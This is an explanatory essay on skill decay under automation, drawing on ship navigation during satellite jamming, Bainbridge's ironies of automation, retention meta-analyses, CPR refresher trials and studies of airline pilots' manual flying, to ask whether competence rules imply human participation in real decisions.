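# Whether human skills can be kept up without practice on real decisions

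## The question and why it matters for rules about automation

When a machine takes over a task, a law or an employer can still require people to be able to do it, usually because the machine might fail. But trained abilities weaken when people stop using them, which psychologists call skill decay. If simulators and exercises can prevent this decay, people can stay competent while the machine does all the real work. If not, requiring people to be competent means requiring them to keep making some of the real decisions.

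Navigation at sea is a current example. A modern merchant ship has a receiver that finds its position using signals from satellite systems such as GPS and shows it on an electronic chart. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, still expects officers to be able to find their position without the receiver. Its *STCW Code Table A-II/1* (2025) sets the minimum standard for officers in charge of a watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. They must be able to find the ship's position from the sun and stars, from landmarks, lighthouses and buoys, and by dead reckoning, which means calculating it from the ship's course and speed since the last known position, allowing for wind, tide and current.

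In March 2026, interference with satellite signals disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman (UT Radionavigation Laboratory, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, 2026). In October the British government advised the maritime sector to plan for such disruption and to practise the alternatives to GPS (Yachting Monthly, *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026). A month later, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques. The officers should already have held certificates in these techniques, so the retraining suggests that their employers did not take a certificate as proof of current ability.

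Noticing the failure can be the hard part. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. gCaptain reported that in the first quarter of 2025, the displayed positions of affected ships jumped by 6,300 km on average. Any officer would notice a jump that large, but might miss an error of a few hundred metres. For *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025), Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues interviewed 21 ship's officers, 10 of whom had experienced interference with navigation equipment. One described false ship positions near Taiwan on the system that ships use to broadcast their positions. The crew relied on that display so heavily that disbelieving it took "a concerted effort".

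Skill also cannot fix some failures. In GPS World's *RIN report how GNSS interference harms maritime safety*, the Royal Institute of Navigation warns that traditional techniques cannot overcome interference where satellite receivers feed a ship's other critical systems. A rule about human ability is useful only where a capable person would still have the means to act.

### Skill, and what happens to it without use

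Skill is more than knowing the steps of a task. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a novice chef who has memorised every step of a difficult recipe but cannot prepare it precisely under time pressure. Similarly, an officer may remember that a sextant measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star, yet fail to get a usable position from one.

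Motor skill coordinates perception and movement. The navigator uses it to hold the sextant steady on a moving deck while bringing the sun's image down to the horizon. Cognitive skill is skill in recalling, tracking, diagnosing and planning. The navigator needs it to turn the measured angle into a position and to keep estimating the ship's position between fixes. It is also needed for the cross-checks that the chart publisher Admiralty (2025) recommends for detecting interference, such as comparing the depth on the chart with the depth under the ship. Judgement is skill in choosing well when no procedure settles the answer. For example, an officer who half trusts the ship's position has to decide whether to carry on through a crowded strait at night, slow down or anchor.

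Evidence about one of these abilities may not hold for the others. Tatel's review, for instance, covers only skills with a motor component and excludes any that a person could demonstrate by talking. It can support conclusions about handling a sextant far more directly than about deciding when to anchor.

Researchers measure skill decay over a retention interval, the time between the last practice and the test. Tatel describes two long-standing explanations for the loss. One is that the memory weakens with time, and the other is that later learning interferes with retrieving it.

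People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. Some of the earliest experiments on skill, as Tatel describes them, measured this relearning. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Another investigator learned to type over five months and tested how quickly the skill returned after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, performance had usually dropped after the gap, but relearning took less time than the original learning. The experimenters often tested only themselves or one or two colleagues, so the studies show that relearning happens but provide little evidence of how fast it is for most people.

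Relearning a skill helps only someone who has time for it, and an officer who loses the satellite signal in a narrow channel may have only minutes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a theoretical paper about people who check work alongside automated tools, gives an arithmetic example in which a team loses a tenth of its ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To meet a fixed standard throughout the wait, the team has to start about 37 percent above it.

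The question concerns unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the automated help switched off. Good results with the help on are weak evidence of it. A person can also fail when taking over from the machine without having lost any skill. Gan and Gan distinguish the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated from the expert who has not been following the situation, and from someone who defers to a machine that is wrong. A test that announces beforehand that the machine is off will detect lost competence but not the other two problems.

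### Ways of practising

Live practice means doing the task on real cases, with real consequences. Simulator practice means doing it on an imitation of the real system that responds to the person's actions. A drill is a short, repeated exercise of one procedure, such as taking a compass bearing on a lighthouse and plotting it.

Other arrangements fall between real work and rehearsal. A planted case is an artificial case that a supervisor inserts into real work without telling the worker which one it is. A shadow decision is a decision that a person makes and records on a real case but that nobody acts on. The table compares what a learner gets from each.

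| Form of practice | Real case | Surprise | Consequences | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live practice | Yes | Only when something unusual happens | Yes | Often late or unclear |
| Shadow decision | Yes | As in live practice | No | Only if the outcome reveals the better choice |
| Planted case | No | Yes | None from the case itself | Reliable, since the supervisor knows the answer |
| Simulator practice | No | Partial, since trainees expect trouble | No | Prompt and detailed |
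| Drill | No | Little | No | Prompt, but limited to one procedure |

Whether a substitute for real work is good enough depends on transfer, the degree to which practice in one setting improves performance in another. If an officer practises sun sights in a simulator and then takes better ones at sea, the practice has transferred. Better scores in the simulator do not show this. Transfer also matters for live practice, because routine work seldom includes the emergencies that call for the skill. An officer who fixes the ship's position by landmarks every clear afternoon gets no practice at doubting a plausible but false signal at night.

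### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation weakens the human operators who back it up. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who see human operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that could not be automated. These typically include watching the automatic controls and taking over when the controls fail. Automation has also removed the ordinary manual work that used to keep operators fit to take over.

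Bainbridge described the loss of manual skill and cognitive skill separately. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. The ability to judge when and how much to adjust deteriorates with disuse, so a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. This operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

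People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge added that working knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results, and that without practical exercises, operators will not understand or remember much of what they are taught in a classroom. The people who monitored the automated plants of 1983 had mostly run plants by hand, and the new systems were, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". Their successors would not have those skills. Maintaining a skill is therefore a separate problem from acquiring it, and a method that solves the first may not solve the second.

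Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge, however well trained. Watching the machine does not reliably provide it either. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

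Bainbridge's first remedy for fading manual skill was to give operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift. Where that was impossible, she recommended simulator practice. A very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions needed a faithful and expensive one. No simulator could reproduce faults that nobody had foreseen, so training for extreme situations had to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Bainbridge thus did not claim that only real work maintains skill, although later writers sometimes draw that conclusion. She ended with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

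A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Gan and Gan have since made a related point with a formal model of an organisation that pays for both human practice and human errors. A better automated checker makes each extra unit of human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation rationally keeps less of it. In their example, people working with the best checker detect 99.3 percent of errors, against 86.8 percent with the weakest. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 21.5 percent in the organisation that had the best checker and 75.0 percent in the one that had the weakest. These figures come from a simulation with chosen parameters, so they show how skill could decline without anyone being careless, but not how often this happens.

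### Rules about ability and rules about taking part

A competence rule requires people to be able to do a task, regardless of who or what normally does it. An example is the IMO's requirement that officers be able to navigate by the sun and stars.

A participation rule requires people to do some share of the real task. In the United States, for example, a nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, as Gan and Gan note.

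A company can satisfy a competence rule with training and tests while handing every real case to the machine. A participation rule requires it to give up some of the machine's speed and savings, and where the machine performs better than people, somebody has to bear the results of worse decisions. If competence turns out to depend on taking part in real decisions, legislators who require competence may be imposing these losses even though they would hesitate to do so openly.

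Existing competence rules often leave open how people gain or keep their skills. For position-finding, the IMO accepts evidence from one or more of several sources, including service at sea and, where appropriate, approved simulator training. For radar, it asks for simulator evidence plus service at sea. In Britain, *07. Deck* (2023), a review of the officers' syllabus, kept the sextant as essential and suggested adding a practical element for students to complete at sea. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority but, as Gan and Gan observe, does not specify how those people stay competent once AI performs the routine work.

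### The argument in premises

The argument that a competence rule contains a hidden participation rule runs as follows.

1. A competence rule requires that people be able to do the task unaided.
2. That ability fades without practice.
3. Only practice on real decisions preserves it.
4. Therefore a competence rule requires that some real decisions be left to people.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from the wording and purpose of the rules, and from how regulators test officers. A rule may require an officer to take over completely, or only to notice a fault and stop the ship safely, which takes different abilities. If an examiner leaves the automated help on during a test, the examiner is not enforcing a requirement of unaided ability, even if the rule states one.

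Premise 2 can be tested by training people, letting time pass and testing them again. Researchers have run many such experiments. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 1,344 measured effects from 457 reports, though only for skills with a motor component. For cognitive skill and judgement, more of the evidence has to come from tests of working professionals, where it is harder to separate the effects of disuse from those of age, workload or a change in the cases they see.

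Premise 3 makes the strongest claim, because a single adequate substitute for real decisions would refute it. Studies of transfer bear directly on it, especially those that train some people on a simulator and others on the job, then test both groups on real work. Professions whose members must stay ready for events they almost never face also provide evidence, but their record is harder to interpret than an experiment, because a profession that has gone decades without a crisis has had no real test of its rehearsals in that time. The answer may also differ by type of skill, in which case the conclusion would hold for some competence rules and not others.

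## How fast skills fade, and how often drills must refresh them

The faster a skill fades, the more often people have to practise it to satisfy a competence rule. If ten minutes a year is enough, the rule costs an employer almost nothing. If officers need ten minutes a month on each of thirty procedures, they will spend sixty hours a year on drills, and the employer may find it cheaper to let them do some of the real work.

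### The average rate of loss

Experimenters score skills in different units, such as centimetres from a target, seconds taken or steps completed. To combine the results, reviewers convert each change into an effect size by dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. If newly trained navigators average 70 points on a test of sun sights, with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls to 65 after a gap in practice, the effect size is −0.5. A navigator who started in the middle of the group and lost a full standard deviation would now rank with the bottom sixth of the newly trained.

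*Procedural skill retention and decay*, the meta-analysis of skills with a motor component, found that the average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed and measures that mix the two. For the imaginary navigators, 0.08 is less than one point a month, but the loss is more serious when compared with what the training had added. Without use, people lost half of their improvement in accuracy after about 6.5 months, in speed after 13 months, and on mixed measures after 11.

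Tatel's dissertation, which used nearly the same data, gives the estimated share of the training gain that people still have at different times.

| Measure | Gain from training, in standard deviations | Kept after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 68% | 52% | 20% | None |
| Speed | 1.89 | 83% | 72% | 52% | 12% |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 69% | 61% | 46% | 16% |

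The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, more than 80 percent of the mixed results come from medical and dental tasks, while the other two rows cover a wider range of tasks. The difference between a monthly loss of 0.08 and one of 0.06 could also be due to chance.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. The length of the gap accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation between results for accuracy, and 5 percent for speed. Nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week, and only 29 of 493 were longer than six months, so the figures for 12 and 24 months depend on few studies.

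Accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on artificial laboratory tasks, such as tracking a moving dot, but by only about 0.05 on real-world tasks. Real-world tasks showed a bigger drop at the outset, but the predicted loss after six months was still only about 0.6 standard deviations, against 1.1 for laboratory tasks. For military and transport tasks, the group closest to navigation, accuracy hardly declined as the gap grew longer, though there were only 66 results. Skill at complex tasks also tended to fade more slowly than skill at simple ones. Tatel could not tell whether realism or complexity was responsible, since the realistic tasks were also more complex. The overall figure of 0.08 probably overstates the monthly loss in many jobs.

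### Errors in the estimates

Testing also makes skills look more durable than they are, because a test is itself a form of practice. Tatel describes a golfer who returns after a long break, misses the first putt by more than two feet and then leaves the next nine within six inches of the hole. An average over the ten putts hides the bad first one, yet in an emergency the first attempt may be the only one that matters. Tatel used first attempts where researchers reported them, but many published only an overall score. Of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, 378 showed people performing better after the gap than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when the test may have served as extra training, but 122 came from longer gaps.

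People may also change how they trade speed against accuracy. A nurse who feels rusty might work more slowly and make no more errors than before, so accuracy scores alone would show no loss. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes 150 people who learned four tasks, two of them versions of air traffic control, and were tested a month later. How much skill they seemed to have lost depended on how the experimenters measured and analysed it, especially because people were relearning during the test.

 

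The choice of subjects may bias the estimates in the other direction. Each result compares performance at the end of training with performance after a gap, so most of them describe people who had just learned the task. Someone with twenty years of experience may forget more slowly, and the records of airline pilots and military surgeons are a more direct test of this.

Tatel also looked at people who had some chance to perform the task during the gap, through an earlier test, a simulator or a work placement. Their accuracy fell by only about 0.02 standard deviations a month, against 0.08 for everyone else. This is weaker support for occasional drills than it appears, because the two groups started from different points. The fitted line for people with some practice begins about 0.8 standard deviations below their level at the end of training, and the line for the others only 0.2 below. The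 predicted loss is therefore larger with practice until about ten months have passed. The studies that allowed practice probably differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used, since practice is unlikely to have made people worse. To find out how much drills help, experimenters have to assign people to them at random.

### Cognitive skill and a naval war game

None of these rates covers purely cognitive skill. A 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues included both cognitive and physical tasks and, as Tatel reports, found that skill faded more on the cognitive ones. It also found that people tested within a week of training had already lost about one standard deviation. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills with a motor component, the loss of accuracy within a week was 0.13 standard deviations.

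Part of the explanation may be that several experiments in the 1998 review asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, which lack the meaning that connects an officer's knowledge of tides and currents. In a later meta-analysis of 111 results from work-related training, skills again faded most on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and few physical ones. But complex tasks showed only modest losses, and there was no clear linear relation between the length of the gap in practice and the amount of skill lost.

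Few experiments have tested complex decisions after months without practice. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) taught 192 paid participants to play Fleet Command, a computer simulation of modern naval warfare. Players direct ships and aircraft, manage sensors and weapons, and gain or lose points according to what they destroy and fail to protect. The maximum score is 100, and beginners averaged about −90 on their first mission. Everyone had ten sessions of about an hour, which one group spread over two weeks and the other completed in one week. After eight weeks without play, both groups repeated the last mission they had practised, then tried one they had never seen.

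| Average score | Training over two weeks | Training over one week |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Same mission after eight weeks | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| Unfamiliar mission after eight weeks | −13.6 | −14.6 |
| Practised mission after four more sessions | 23.7 | 19.2 |

The group that trained over two weeks lost almost nothing. The other group lost about a quarter of a standard deviation, then passed its earlier level after four refresher sessions. Arthur and colleagues suggest that the extra breaks helped because trainees forgot a little during each one and had to recover it in the next session. Some participants' timetables prevented fully random assignment, but the two groups started with similar scores. The result shows that a complex cognitive skill can survive two months without practice, but not how an expert would fare after two years.

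The results from the unfamiliar mission are a bigger problem for a competence rule. The mission involved new equipment, a differently defended enemy and two simultaneous attacks, and the group that had kept its skill did no better on it than the group that had not. An examiner who used the same scenario every year would have passed people who could not cope with a new one.

Watching others helped a little here. During the eight weeks, some participants watched short weekly videos of good and bad play. The videos made no difference to scores on the familiar mission, but on the unfamiliar one viewers averaged between −10 and −12, against −17 for everyone else. Of 76 participants who could watch the videos online whenever they liked, only 22 did, even though the two best scores after the break would earn cash prizes. An employer who only makes refresher material available should not expect most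 staff to use it.

### How often to refresh

Suppose a regulator wants officers to keep at least 90 percent of the accuracy they gained in training. The regulator can work out a rough interval between drills from the estimate that half the gain disappears in 6.5 months, but the interval depends on how the loss is spread over that time.

If skill declines at a constant rate, people lose a tenth of the gain in 1.3 months, half in 6.5 months and all of it in 13 months.

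If the decline is exponential, people lose the same fraction of what remains every month. The share they still have after *t* months is 0.5^(*t*/6.5). It falls to 0.9 when *t* = 6.5 × ln(0.9) / ln(0.5), or after about one month. The interval is shorter because an exponential curve falls fastest at the start.

The same arithmetic gives intervals for other measures and for a looser standard.

| Measure | Keep 90%, straight line | Keep 90%, exponential | Keep 75%, straight line | Keep 75%, exponential |
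|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.3 months | 1.0 month | 3.3 months | 2.7 months |
| Speed | 2.6 months | 2.0 months | 6.5 months | 5.4 months |
| Mixed | 2.2 months | 1.7 months | 5.5 months | 4.6 months |

It is unclear whether skill fades along a straight line or a curve. Tatel found that curves fitted no better than straight lines for speed or mixed measures. A curve fitted better for accuracy, but it implied that skill sometimes rises as the gap in practice gets longer, so Tatel kept the straight line. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* (Wijlens, 2019) followed 38 beginners who had learned to correct an aircraft's roll and pitch on a laboratory display. Retests over six months suggested that they lost skill quickly at first and then more slowly, as an exponential curve would predict. They regained the skill faster than they had first acquired it.

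Both calculations assume that people have their full skill when training ends and lose it gradually. Tatel's fitted line for accuracy starts 0.25 standard deviations below full skill, a loss of about 17 percent of the training gain. Taken literally, no schedule of drills could keep 90 percent of the gain, and keeping 75 percent would take a drill about every month and a half. The initial drop may reflect a rapid loss in the first few days that a straight line cannot fit. If so, the first refresher should come soon after the course.

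The calculations also assume that one drill fully restores the skill, which then fades as quickly as before. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic if repeated practice slows forgetting. But the intervals are for the average person, so a regulator who wants nearly everyone to meet the standard would need shorter ones.

Another option is to train people above the standard at the start, as in Gan and Gan's example. On the exponential curve, officers whose training gain was 25 percent larger than required could wait about two months before falling below the requirement. Longer initial training can thus replace some drills, although it adds only limited time before skills fall below the standard.

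### Cardiopulmonary resuscitation

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) allows a direct test of these intervals. A rescuer compresses the chest of someone whose heart has stopped and gives breaths to keep oxygen moving round the body. Many hospital staff must be ready to perform CPR at any moment but seldom perform it on a patient. They can practise on a manikin that records the depth and speed of each compression.

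*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session they did two minutes of CPR with visual feedback and coaching, and repeated it until they reached an "excellent" standard or had made three attempts. "Excellent" meant that at least 90 percent of compressions were 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest rising fully each time. The analysis included 167 people, and performance did not differ between the groups at the start.

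| Practice interval | Share who reached the standard after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice clearly beat every other schedule, which fits the interval of about a month calculated above. But more than four in ten people who practiced monthly still missed the standard. The monthly group also had many more sessions than the others, so the trial cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The same number of sessions on a different schedule might have worked as well.

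*Basic Life Support Training Methods for Health Science Students* describes an older trial in which 606 nursing students either practised for six minutes a month or did not practise. Without practice, students' compressions became shallower and they delivered less air, but their hand placement and compression rate held up as well as those of the students who practised. At twelve months, a refresher was enough for them to catch up.

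Two newer trials found no benefit from particular schedules. Waldolf, Dion and colleagues (2023), in *The timing of booster sessions may not improve resuscitation skill retention*, gave hospital staff in Ottawa a ten-minute booster three weeks after a course, a booster after eight weeks, or none. Four months after the course, the 73 people who completed the trial scored about the same in all three groups, between 9.5 and 10.2 on a 13-point checklist. All three had improved slightly since the end of the course, though staff took about eight seconds longer to deliver a defibrillator shock. Nearly all had trained in CPR before, and the test at the end of the course used the same scenario as the final test, so the earlier test may have worked as a booster for everyone. Only 16 people remained in the eight-week booster group, too few to reveal a modest benefit.

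In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) compared practice every three months with practice every six months among 43 medical students. They found no significant difference and concluded that six months may be enough. But with so few students, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Estimated scores for compression depth, for example, were 83 percent at three months and 75 percent at six.

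These results conflict less than they appear to, because neither newer trial tested monthly practice, and the 2019 trial also found little difference between three-month and six-month intervals. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, similarly found that studies with refreshers at least once a month reported better performance in simulation, while those with less frequent refreshers had mixed results or found a decline. Sessions as short as two minutes a month showed promise, although frequent retraining can lead many participants to drop out.

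How often people must retrain depends heavily on where the examiner sets the pass mark. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study in which medical students retained 90 percent of their CPR skill after one month and 74 percent after 18 months. On those figures, someone content with 70 percent could wait 18 months or more before retraining. But Tatel cites another study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. A modest fall in the average score can push most of a group below a demanding pass mark. If a legislator requires "competence" without defining it, whoever writes the test therefore determines how often people must practice and most of what that costs.

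### From manikins to patients

If CPR skill carries over from manikins to patients, CPR drills are evidence that people can keep up a skill without making real decisions. A manikin lies on the floor in a quiet room, and in the Ottawa trial it showed a green light when compressions were good enough. On a ward, staff must first recognise that the patient's heart has stopped, then work around colleagues and equipment on a body that may not resemble the manikin.

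The trials above measured performance on manikins, not patient outcomes. A more recent trial with paramedics, *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, compared 10 to 15 minutes of practice every four weeks with a yearly course, and it also measured results in simulation. According to the review of CPR for children, the gains from frequent refreshers cannot be directly linked to patient outcomes.

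There is indirect evidence of a benefit. *Virtual reality, real-world rhythm* cites research in which cardiac arrest patients were more likely to survive to discharge and to 30 days where health staff had received resuscitation training. But hospitals that train their staff well may also have more staff and better equipment, so training may not explain all of the difference. Even if training in general helps, that doesn't show that monthly practice saves more lives than yearly practice.

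A direct test would be difficult because each member of staff sees few cardiac arrests, several people usually take part in each resuscitation, and survival depends on the patient's illness as well as on the compressions. Experimenters would probably have to randomise whole hospitals to different practice schedules and follow them for years. They could get an answer sooner by recording the quality of compressions on patients. This would test whether skills practised in drills carry over to patients, even if it could not show an effect on survival.

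*Impact of Quality Improvement Bundle on Compliance with Resuscitation Guidelines* assessed how well staff followed guidelines during real cardiac arrests in children. The programme it studied combined hands-on training with debriefing, in which a team reviews a resuscitation afterwards to find out what went wrong. Earlier research had linked debriefing after real resuscitations to better CPR and higher survival. Staff received both, so an improvement could come from the drills, from discussing real cases, or from the two together. Only an improvement from the drills alone would show that practice on a manikin can replace practice on patients.

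## Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand

Automation does most of the steering and navigating on normal airline flights, so pilots practise some parts of the job every day and others hardly ever. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many pilots flew far less or stopped altogether, so they lost practice at every part of the job, including operating the automation.

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. When pilots steer by hand, they can still follow the flight director, a marker on the main display that shows which way to steer. If they switch the flight director off too and work from the basic instruments, they are flying on "raw data".

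*Pilot Handling Skills*, an industry article, roughly estimates that a pilot who logs 900 hours in a year may fly by hand for fewer than five of them. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) collected figures from 66 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline. In the previous month, they had averaged 25 flights but only three manual approaches.

### A Boeing 747 without its computers

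In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. They could still control the aircraft well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same difference between skills in pilots who had never stopped working.

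The researchers tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. Each spent about five hours in a full-motion simulator at NASA, flying into an airport that was new to most of them. An experienced copilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not give advice or point out mistakes.

The pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. While descending towards the airport on raw data, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could easily be chance. A few drifted off the final approach path, but they noticed quickly and broke off the approach. They had more trouble climbing away from the runway, where they missed the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions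 in one of the two hand-flown conditions and on 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 had trained in this method, but none still practised it. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

| Task | Pilots who made an error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
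| Descend to the assigned altitudes | 4 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the approach | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the beacon equipment. The serious errors came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the flight management computer normally checks. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

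In the last part of the test, the experimenters introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
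| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The stall warning shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the group had no more than two warnings before they solved the problem, and the others had between four and thirteen. This was the hardest of the three faults, because every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong and the pilots could not find the true speed by checking other instruments. Some of their trouble may therefore have come from the difficulty of the problem rather than any loss of skill.

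Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The players of the naval war game had similar difficulty with a mission they had never seen.

The experiment shows that experienced, working pilots lacked some of the abilities they would need if the automation failed. It cannot show how much ability they had lost, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. The pilots said that their early training had been thorough, but this does not establish how skilled they once were, and some of them may never have navigated well by beacon. There was also no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft. The results would worry a regulator enforcing a competence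 rule whether or not the pilots had once had these abilities, but they are weaker evidence that skills fade without practice.

### Whether watching the computer counts as practice

Pilots are supposed to follow what the flight management computer does and check it against their charts. If they do, they rehearse navigation in their heads on every flight, even though the computer does the navigating. Casner and colleagues tested this by asking the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer was on, and 5 percent of the time when they had to navigate for themselves.

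Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering had no clear connection with errors in controlling the plane by hand. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots who don't follow what the computer is doing may lose the skills it replaces, while those who do follow it keep them.

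But with 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8. A simpler explanation is that someone who daydreams easily may lose track of the flight during the test itself, without having forgotten how to navigate. To tell which explanation is right, experimenters would have to get some pilots to monitor more actively for months and then test all the pilots without the computer. Casner and colleagues called for research of this kind, but questioned whether people can improve much at watching a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had raised the same doubt three decades earlier.

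### Recent practice and total experience

Other researchers have measured hand control more precisely and found that it does suffer. Ebbatson had the 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator after a routine licence check, which all of them had passed. Examiners rated the handling skills of 78 percent as desirable and those of 22 percent as tolerable but noticeably weaker. Total flying hours, which ranged from 500 to 17,900, did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Recent hand flying did, especially with how well pilots held their airspeed. Other research has identified poor airspeed control as a cause of many accidents involving poor manual flying.

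*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, supports this with a larger sample. A European airline chose 126 of its Airbus pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for a flying test. Each flew a ten-minute approach to Munich by hand on raw data, in gusty wind and low cloud. Short-haul pilots land much more often than long-haul pilots, so the design separated recent practice from experience.

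| Group | Number | Average age | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and that the type of flying predicted accuracy better than anything else they examined. Age is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the long-haul first officers were younger than the short-haul captains and had left flight school more recently.

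The aircraft might explain some of the difference between the two groups. The long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the A320 that the short-haul pilots flew. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft. Its analysis of the same flights also found that short-haul pilots were more likely to make continual small corrections to their descent, while long-haul pilots more often tolerated a steady error.

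Both groups flew highly automated aircraft, so the comparison shows what happens when pilots make fewer landings but does not isolate the effect of automation. An earlier simulator study by Veillette came closer to doing so. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues write in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that Veillette's pilots who were used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than those used to conventional ones.

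These findings conflict with Casner's less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the needle showing the approach path reached the end of its scale. Pilots could become much less precise without crossing those limits. The European researchers recorded every small deviation, studied nearly eight times as many pilots, and did not need volunteers. Casner and colleagues also described hand control as somewhat rusty and recommended more practice on raw data.

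Whether rustiness matters depends on the standard pilots must meet. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, probably including many of the pilots in the larger study. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence, so about a quarter of the captains would have failed a formal test of a skill their job still officially required. With so few failures, the gap between the groups could be due to chance, but the difference in their average accuracy was much clearer.

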